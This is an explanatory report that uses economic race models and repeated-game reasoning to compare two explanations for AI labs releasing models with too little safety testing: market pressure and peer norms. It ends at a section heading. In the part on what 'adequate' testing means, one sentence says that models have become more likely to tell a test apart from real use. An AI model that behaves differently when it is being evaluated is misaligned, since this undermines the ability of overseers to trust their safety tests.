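# Why AI developers release systems without adequate safety testing: market pressure or community norms

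## What counts as an unsafe release, and the two explanations for it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them or give them away. People in the field call these companies labs. Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards against misuse. Sometimes a lab releases a model before this work is as thorough as the lab has said it should be.

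The market account is that developers release systems without adequate testing because rivals, customers and investors make delay too expensive. The norms account is that developers test about as much as their peers do and expect, and that nobody whose opinion they value objects to a hasty release. The remedy depends on which is right. If it is the market account, appeals from colleagues will achieve little until law or customers make hasty releases less profitable, whereas under the norms account a shift of opinion among developers could increase testing a good deal by itself.

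### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the path to release. The developer trains a base model on a very large amount of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months. It then refines the model with narrower data and human feedback, alternating between refinement and testing until the model meets its specification. Engineers combine the model with other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Finally, the company opens the product to users or publishes the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download. The second kind of release, known as open weights, cannot be undone.

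Most of the safety work discussed here happens between refinement and release. Staff run capability evaluations, which are standard tests for abilities such as assisting in a cyberattack. Red teams, some of them from outside the company, act as adversaries and look for ways around the safeguards. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. These frameworks commonly require an evaluation before the safeguards are added and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, and some labs have an internal panel that does this. When a lab releases a model, it usually reports the tests in a published system card, also called a model card.

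A lab can cut corners at any of these points. It can give the red team fewer days, or a version of the model without the tools that users will have. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which testers' findings changed with who was on the team, how many rounds of attacks they ran and the model's access to tools, so a clean result from a hurried test is weak evidence of safety. The lab can also launch with unfinished safeguards, or publish the card too late for outsiders to object before the release.

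The decision to release is harder to see from outside. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. A less careful developer could have treated the same inconclusive results as a pass. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for validating the risks a developer chooses to accept before release.

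### What "adequate" means

A release is unsafe if the developer makes an AI system available before it has had the safety testing or safeguards that its risks call for. This definition depends on what the developer knew at the time, and only indirectly on what happened next. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, sets two conditions for responsible development: most people would consider the risks tolerable, given their severity, and would also accept the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. Releasing a powerful model that nobody tested fails the second condition and is unsafe even if the model never hurts anyone.

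People disagree about how much evidence is enough. Aviation and nuclear power set explicit numerical limits on risk, which AI labs' frameworks typically lack. No amount of testing would remove all doubt, because tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Some companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from models and other technologies already available. Under that standard, every incautious release by a rival makes it easier for a company to justify its own.

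Outsiders can usually establish that a release departed from some known standard. The firmest standard is the lab's own policy, because the lab has already agreed to it. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level, and OpenAI's required a halt to development at its "critical" level until the safeguards were good enough. But labs write these policies and can loosen them. Where the policy is vague, outsiders can compare the release with past practice, such as the weeks of testing or the number of outside testers, though testing may also get shorter because the tools have improved. A third standard is the opinion of the testers, who know the model well and can say whether they had enough time, but the public hears mainly from those unhappy enough to speak.

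### The market account

Askell and colleagues argue that market pressure can lead developers to test too little. Testing takes money and time, and time is especially valuable when there is a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from releasing before rivals. An early developer can make it hard for customers to switch and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Customers cannot easily tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, so they do not pay more for it. Part of any harm also falls on people who neither built nor bought the system. When one lab saves time by testing less, it moves ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to test less too. The labs end up in much the same order as if all had been careful, but with riskier systems than any of them wanted. This is a collective action problem, which economists analyze in detail with formal models of races.

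The reasoning fits into one line. Suppose that each of two labs either tests properly or cuts testing, and that one of them puts the probability of the other testing properly at *p*. It does better by testing properly itself if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

where *a* is what it gains if both test, *b* if it alone tests, *c* if it alone cuts, and *d* if both cut. A large first-mover advantage raises *c* and lowers *b*. Once *c* exceeds *a* and *d* exceeds *b*, cutting pays whatever the rival does, even if both labs would prefer *a* to *d*.

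The chain contains two separate problems, an externality and a contest. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. A lab with no competitors would still neglect such harms, because it would test only as much as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. The contest requires a rival, because speed is worth more when someone else may release first. So on the market account, ending the competition would increase testing but not necessarily make it adequate.

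Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point in their argument is first-mover advantage, which does not always exist. A latecomer can free-ride on the leader's research and enter with a better idea of the market and the rules. They present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario and therefore assume that companies seek only profit, though they say they do not find this plausible. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of a failure. If that is right, competition undermines safety only where companies bear little of that cost.

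Labs have themselves offered the market explanation. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark wrote that companies may prefer to release safe systems but believe they can't, because others might beat them to market. Bengio and colleagues give a more guarded version, describing the problem as a market failure. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They write that companies "may" face this trade-off and do not estimate its size.

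Bengio and colleagues are no more confident about voluntary safety measures. Several leading developers have adopted common measures voluntarily, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether these work in the long run. They cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that these were fulfilled unevenly, and they note that no standardised external audits of the safety frameworks exist. This lack of evidence matters because voluntary measures that held up under strong competition would count heavily against the market explanation.

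### The norms account

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe both that others follow it and that others think they should. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a similar definition by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Brushing one's teeth is common but isn't a social norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. A lab that pays for a month of outside testing is following a norm if it does so because other labs do and would think less of it otherwise, but not if it does so because the results are useful.

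The economists Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, define a norm by the shared standard alone, whether or not people live up to it. On their usage developers could have a norm of thorough testing that most of them break. They model the pull of a norm as a cost of falling short. Carried over to testing, a developer who does an amount *t*, where the standard is *t\**, gets

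*x* − *γ*(*t\** − *t*)²

for any *t* below *t\**, where *x* is the material payoff and *γ* is how much the developer minds deviating. A developer with a *γ* of zero is the profit-seeker of the market account.

The standard itself can change. Fehr and Schurtenberger find good evidence for a norm of conditional cooperation, the willingness to make sacrifices for the common good as long as enough others do. Under such a norm, *t\** follows what peers do on average, so developers reciprocate both caution and haste. Testing can also decline slowly if each developer does slightly less than it expects of the rest. Developers then find that their expectations were too high, lower them, and test even less the next time.

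Peers can also impose sanctions (penalties for breaking a rule), from public criticism to exclusion from the group. Whether they do so also depends on how others behave. In one experiment that Fehr and Schurtenberger review, bystanders could pay to fine the players of a two-person game. About 46% of them fined a player who had exploited a cooperative partner, but only 21% did so when both players had behaved selfishly. If developers judge one another in this way, a lab that rushes a release after a rival has done so can expect milder criticism than the rival.

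A norm doesn't necessarily favour caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes harmful or widely unpopular norms that persist, and experiments in which punishment by peers kept an inefficient norm in place. Developers might admire whoever ships first, or regard keeping a model's weights private as a breach of scientific openness. They could then release early to win their peers' approval.

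Bicchieri, like Fehr and Schurtenberger, writes about people in groups, so applying their theory to labs extends it. Parts of the theory also appear in writings that give the market explanation. Askell and colleagues list trust that others will reciprocate as one of the conditions for cooperation, and OpenAI recommended praising developers who keep to high safety standards and reproaching those who don't.

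Fehr and Schurtenberger also warn that researchers can explain almost any behaviour as obedience to a norm unless they identify the norm independently. Anyone who defends the norms account therefore has to say what the norm was, and who shared it, before looking at how much testing the labs did. Anyone who defends the market account has to be similarly careful, because inadequate testing at almost any lab could be blamed on some competitor.

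### Telling them apart

If one lab cuts its testing and a rival soon does the same, either market pressure or community norms could explain what we observe. The first lab's speed may have increased the business its rival would lose by being cautious, or it may have changed what developers expect of each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) illustrates this difficulty. Pairs of participants played competing companies and chose each round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The paper describes such responses as "reciprocal or defensive", but its data cannot show which they were, because every pair raced for the same prize under the same rules. Repeated games of this type all have this problem, because refusing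 to cooperate is both the offence and the only available punishment for it. Behaviour alone therefore does not show whether players are following a norm.

Something has to vary that matters to one account and not to the other. Four comparisons would do this.

| Comparison | Market account predicts | Norms account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rival | Testing rises, up to the level that customers, courts and regulators reward | Little change while the same peers are watching |
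| Keep the market, change the community | No change | Testing moves towards the new community's standard |
| Keep the payoffs, change beliefs about peers | No change, if cutting pays whatever the rival does | Testing follows the beliefs |
| Add peer disapproval of haste that costs no sales | No change | Testing rises |

Each comparison is hard to make in practice. A lab's rivals are usually also its peers, so a lab that tests more after a competitor leaves the market may be responding to the loss of a bad example rather than to weaker competition. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which the commercial threat disappears while the professional community stays the same. Self-selection makes the effect of a change in community hard to isolate, because cautious people may seek out cautious employers. A difference between two labs in the same market could then reflect whom they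 hired rather than the influence of their community.

Beliefs about peers need particular care, because *p* in the inequality above is itself such a belief. If testing is profitable only when the rival also tests, even a lab that cares only about profit will test more once it trusts the rival. It is therefore safer to vary what developers think their peers approve of, which doesn't directly enter that calculation, than what they think their peers do. Disapproval usually has commercial effects too, because labs compete for talent and researchers who think badly of a lab may turn down its job offers. A study of criticism therefore has to check for effects on recruitment and investment as well as sales.

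Standards may also slip without any change in the market or in what peers think. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes an organisational drift in which each generation of systems that reaches users without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. Developers may also disagree about the risk, so one may consider a test unnecessary while another thinks skipping it is cutting corners.

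## Economic models of competition between AI labs

In an economic model of a race, each lab cares only about its own payoff and chooses its best response to the others. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no lab would gain by changing alone. The model leaves out any desire for colleagues' approval, so if labs still neglect safety in equilibrium, commercial incentives are enough to explain it, at least under the model's assumptions.

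### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Later authors have extended the model.

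In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety, which adds at most one point to a team's score, rarely changes the winner.

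Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s·e* more to it than losing. The cut hurts only if the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams that has probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

*s·e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*e·n*)

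If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

If two teams with *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1 both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 56% and its expected payoff to 0.508. Its rival has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75. Each team still wins half the time, but a quarter of the races now end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.375. With three teams the probability of disaster is 50%, and with five it is 70%.

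Lower enmity has the opposite effect. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the two-team example, both teams take full precautions. Enmity can come from wanting the profit or from distrusting whoever else would win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. So even in this model of a race, relations between developers can change how careful they are.

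### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. When each team learns its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams know they need to take risks to win, while strong teams can take more care. In equilibrium, a team chooses *s* = *c*/(*e·n* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. In the example with *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, the probability of disaster for two teams rises from 25% to 50%.

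If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes fewer precautions the narrower its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, because at that level the runner-up would have to take too much extra risk to overtake it. The probability of disaster in the example is now about 52%. With enmity of 0.5, the order changes, and disaster is less likely when all capabilities are public (30%) than when each team knows only its own (33%), though it is still least likely when teams know no capabilities, including their own.

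Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, trace much of this result to the assumption that the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so they let the lower-scoring side win sometimes. In their model two states compete, and state *i* wins with probability

exp(*m·k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m·k*ᵢ) + exp(*m·k*ⱼ)]

where *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume that *m* is infinite.

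When states learn each other's capabilities, those with very different capabilities compete less, but those with similar capabilities cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of reduced competition only if the race is highly decisive (a high *m* in their model). In the case they plot, public information is riskier than private information, where each state knows only its own capability, above *m* = 6 and safer below it. Knowing no state's capability, not even one's own, is at least as safe as having private information.

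AI labs can try out each other's released models, so their situation is closer to the public-information case. Whether that makes them more or less careful depends on *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to quantify. They also considered the case where the loser's system can cause harm too, which is realistic for labs that all release products. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while the benefit depends partly on the other side.

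### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the probability of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms together devote more of it to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

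The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that size, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

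A firm can rationally build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it first if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and the probability of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Building AGI first is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, while letting a rival build it is worth −6. The firm would be better off if nobody built it, with a payoff of 0, but dropping out would not stop its rival.

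Raising the loss from the catastrophe from 10 to 100 does not change this choice. Winning is now worth −56 and losing −60, so winning is still better by 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds more generally that the risk term appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. The risk cancels in the example because the danger is the same whoever wins. If a firm's own haste adds to the danger, the size of the loss matters again.

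Rivals that can observe and respond to each other may also hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their development speed while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Evenly matched firms pause while their systems are not too far above the threshold, but race once they are well above it. In this model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that less information about capabilities made a race safer.

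Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk changes sign at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. A lab that says it lacks the resources to test properly could therefore be right if the market is concentrated, but this could be a poor argument for more funding if the market is crowded.

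### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the decision to release. Two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, a firm can either release its system or hold it back for beta testing, which gives an imperfect indication of whether it is safe. Releasing the system reveals whether it is safe, and a firm whose system proves unsafe withdraws it before the second period. The firm pays for only part of the harm the system causes before then. An early release loses money on average in the first period, but the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market if its rival follows later.

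Choi and colleagues compare the result with what the two firms would do to maximise their joint profit. If beta testing is perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn in private, so they would jointly do better to wait. But if the first-mover advantage is large enough, both release early anyway.

Two competing developers are more likely to release their systems without adequate testing when the systems are similar, as they tend to be when developers use the same methods. A head start is valuable mainly if both systems turn out to be safe, because a firm whose rival has to withdraw gets the market anyway. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe.

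Competition can also cause too much delay. If beta testing is unreliable and the systems are similar, a rival's launch is an excellent test that costs the other firm nothing. Each firm then has a reason to let the other go first, and sometimes neither releases even though both would profit if both did. For a given first-mover advantage, firms release prematurely when the technology is fairly likely to be safe. When the risk is higher, they wait too long, and when it is higher still, they hold back whether or not they compete.

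The market account therefore predicts haste only where a head start is valuable and a competitor's experience is a poor substitute for one's own tests. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system, which is reasonable for a product on the firm's own servers but not for open weights.

In some cases, waiting and rushing are both equilibria because each firm would do whatever it expected the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the rushed outcome to fear of missing out. The payoffs alone do not determine which outcome occurs, so a norm of caution could prevent the race by changing what each firm expects of the other.

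### Why the models disagree about the number of labs

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches an unusual conclusion about competition: two developers are the worst case, and additional ones make everybody more careful. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, *x*. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but may take it past an unknown threshold, causing a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest developer. If there is no catastrophe, developer *i* wins the prize with probability

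*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + … + *x*_N^α)

where *N* is the number of developers and α measures how strongly the contest favours the stronger product.

The least strict developer sets the overall risk, so any stricter developer can relax its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally lax, even if they value the prize differently. How strict they can be depends only on the developer who values the prize most. Labs that do similar amounts of testing may be following a norm, or they may all be matching their least strict competitor, so similarity alone is weak evidence for the norms account.

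Polborn's model has several equilibria too. Complete recklessness is always one of them, since a developer gains nothing by being careful alone. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which is a natural one for the developers to coordinate on.

In a numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to *x*. With α = 3, Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe probability of about 6.7% for two developers, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. With α = 30, the probabilities are 42%, 32% and 21%. Across these cases, decisiveness (α) makes a much greater difference than the number of developers, although a single developer would take no risk.

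The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from different assumptions about whom a lab's carelessness harms, and when. In their model with no information, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The expected harm from that cut falls as more teams join, because a team's carelessness does damage only if that team wins. Each additional team therefore strengthens the incentive to cut safety.

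In Polborn's model, a developer's carelessness endangers it whether it wins or loses, so the expected harm to the developer changes little as rivals join. The gain from carelessness shrinks, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat many competitors than one. For *N* developers, this gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five. Adding rivals therefore weakens the incentive to be careless, but only if no developer values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe.

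Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive their result from the assumption that the pool of resources is fixed. That assumption suits an industry in which labs compete for the same chips and researchers. It fits less well if each new lab brings in money and staff that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

The effect of adding competitors can vary even within one model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

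These results make any test that counts competitors harder to interpret. If labs became more careful after another company entered the market, that would contradict some versions of the market account but agree with Polborn's. The models agree more about the move from one developer to two, which worsens the outcome in each of them. Comparing a lab that has a serious competitor with a lab that has none is therefore more informative than comparing labs with three and five competitors.

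### How much of the haste comes from the contest

The market-pressure explanation combines a contest for first place with an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each contributes. It models the pace of research rather than testing before release, but the choice is similar because a slower lab is safer and may lose its place.

In one model, three labs go through a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. Knowledge about safety accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all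 three. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a valuable business and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival, by 2.5.

Gan asks by how much another month of delay must reduce the risk before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all labs to maximise their joint payoff, the answer is *r*, the monthly discount rate. The rule still allows for impatience, but no lab gains by getting ahead of the others. For a lab that chooses alone, the required reduction is

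*N·r* + *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

A lab choosing alone counts only one *N*th of the risk that its speed adds, which raises the requirement from *r* to *N·r*. That is the externality. The remaining term is the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative risk by about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule demands. (Gan measures cumulative risk by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe, which is not quite the same as a probability.)

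| Case | Required reduction in risk per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Externality removed, contest kept | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Contest removed, externality kept | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs get through the period in 18 months. Under the common rule it takes 69.

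The contest's share of the difference depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the risk it creates will take more risk for any given prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference.

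Rivalry's average share falls to 44%, less than the externality's, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. So rivalry may explain less than half of the extra danger even if market incentives explain all the haste.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the rate at which computing power grows. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and sets *κ* to the value that makes them choose that share.

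The model therefore takes the speed of the race as given rather than predicting it, and attributes to the contest whatever impatience and the externality don't explain. If labs also hurry because researchers admire whoever gets there first, the estimated effect of commercial competition would include the effect of that admiration.

The fit also fails for some plausible inputs. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes the labs choose a 50% share. The same happens if the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the externality then push labs past 50% even without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so the comparable figure should be higher.

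In the main version of Gan's model, which holds the industry's total risk at a given speed constant, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of risk, competitive pressure is greatest with three labs and weakens with more. Total risk still rises as labs are added in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

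A single cautious lab achieves little. If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. Extra safety work is partly self-defeating because the labs respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

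Labs would slow down, however, if each immediately published all its findings about capability. None could then get ahead, because all would have the same knowledge. Sharing also removes the externality. When labs research separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the added risk. When they share research, its effort moves every lab forward equally, so it gets only a third of the time saving too. Benefit and risk shrink in the same proportion, so each lab balances them as the common rule would.

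Gan presents this as an ideal case. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and keeping research private gives labs a reason to hurry again. The model also omits that foreign competitors could use what domestic labs publish.

### A developer without a rival

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a single developer that can release an algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first. The test may reveal how harmful the algorithm is before the developer decides on a full release.

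In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, customers pay less for an algorithm that they expect to harm them personally, so the developer takes those harms into account. Harm to other people, such as damage to elections, doesn't affect the price. The developer considers this wider harm only because it lives in the same society and suffers some of it. They also assume that the developer is more optimistic than the public about such harm.

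The developer releases to everyone immediately if the price exceeds its own estimate of the cost it will bear from outside harm for each additional user. If the price is 10 and the developer estimates that cost at 4, it releases without a trial. If it shared the public's more pessimistic estimate of 12, it would start with a trial, because a full release would look like a loss and the information would be worth paying for. Neither estimate includes the harm to everyone else, so the developer may test too little even if it is no more optimistic than the public.

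Choi and colleagues also consider a monopolist and find that its release timing suits society only when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. Suppose an unsafe system would do 100 of harm, of which the developer pays 20, while a safe one would bring 10 in profit and 10 in benefits to consumers. The harm ratio is 4 (80/20) and the benefit ratio is 1, so the developer is too eager to release. If consumers received a much larger share of the benefit, it could be too reluctant.

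Optimism is a separate cause of poor testing. A developer that underestimates the danger would test too little even without competition or a lenient norm, and even if it had to pay for all the damage. But beliefs about risk spread among colleagues, so shared optimism could be hard to distinguish from a lenient norm.

### What the models can establish

The models show that market pressure alone could lead labs to release systems without adequate safety testing, even if no lab is malicious, badly informed, or part of a community that admires haste. They also imply that the pressure should be strongest where small leads are decisive and labs bear little of the harm they cause.

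These models cannot show that market pressure is why labs release systems without adequate testing in practice. Their results depend on quantities such as *m*, α and *κ*, for which the economists chose illustrative values or, in Gan's case, a value that reproduces an assumed speed. The equations also don't specify why a lab wants to win. A large enough prize produces the same race whether it is revenue or the respect of other researchers. Distinguishing between these motives requires evidence about how developers behave.

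## Game theory of reciprocity and sanctions between developers

Most race models describe a single contest, but labs release new systems every few months and can see roughly what the others did last time. A lab that cuts its testing today may be worse off later, when its rivals cut theirs in response. Even a lab that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to be careful, provided it expects the others to reciprocate.

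### Caution in a repeated game

Suppose two labs choose at every release whether to test properly or cut testing. The table gives one lab's payoff from a single round in each of two games.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both test properly | 3 | 4 |
| This lab alone cuts | 5 | 3 |
| Both cut | 1 | 2 |
| This lab alone tests properly | 0 | 0 |

If two labs play the prisoner's dilemma only once, both cut safety testing, because each gets a higher payoff by cutting whether its rival tests (5 rather than 3) or cuts (1 rather than 0). Yet both labs would prefer both testing to both cutting.

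Now suppose they play indefinitely, and each values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff today. Both follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: test properly until somebody cuts, then cut forever. A lab that keeps testing earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A lab that cuts earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Testing is at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which gives *δ* ≥ 1/2

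The weight *δ* reflects a lab's patience and the chance of another round. A lab that discounts the next round by 10%, and thinks the race has an even chance of ending before then, has a weight of 0.45 and will cut testing. Cooperation also fails if every lab knows which round is the last. No lab has a reason to test in that round, so the threat of retaliation is empty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

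A sanction from peers makes cooperation easier. If the first lab to cut also loses 1, once, its payoff in that round falls from 5 to 4. The condition becomes

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which gives *δ* ≥ 1/3

A sanction of 2 lowers the threshold to zero, so even a lab that ignores the future will test if its rival tests. The calculation is the same whether the sanction is a lost contract or the chief executive losing the respect of former colleagues.

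Slow detection raises the threshold. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the breach, the lab earns 5 twice, and the threshold without a sanction is about 0.71. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm also ends cooperation permanently. If false alarms occur in 10% of rounds, cooperation lasts ten rounds on average. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be unable to tell whether a competitor is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly. They see some value in forgiveness because it can keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust, though a lab that forgives too readily encourages its rival to breach.

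### When beliefs decide

The other game in the table takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A lab that knows its rival will test does best by testing too, since 4 is more than 3. If it knows the rival will cut, it does best by cutting. When it puts the probability of the rival testing at *p*, it expects 4*p* from testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cutting, so testing is at least as good if

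4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which gives *p* ≥ 2/3

Two labs will therefore both test if each is 70% confident that the other will, but both will cut testing if each is only 60% confident, even though their costs, customers and prizes are the same in both cases. A penalty of 1 for cutting testing would lower the confidence a lab needs before it will test to 1/3.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by cutting safety testing, however confident it is that its rival will test. If cutting gains the lab 1 when its rival also cuts and 2 when its rival tests, greater confidence increases the incentive to cut.

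Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues note. Suppose *δ* = 3/4 and each lab chooses between following the grim trigger and always cutting. Two labs that follow the trigger average 3 a round, with later rounds weighted by *δ*. A lab that always cuts averages 2 against a trigger-follower and 1 against another cutter, while a trigger-follower averages 0.75 against a cutter. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, and a lab should follow the trigger if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will too. With *δ* = 0.6, that threshold rises to 50%.

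A long relationship between labs makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for every lab to cut safety testing. Labs also need a reason to expect caution from each other, and a social norm could provide one.

### Which game describes AI development

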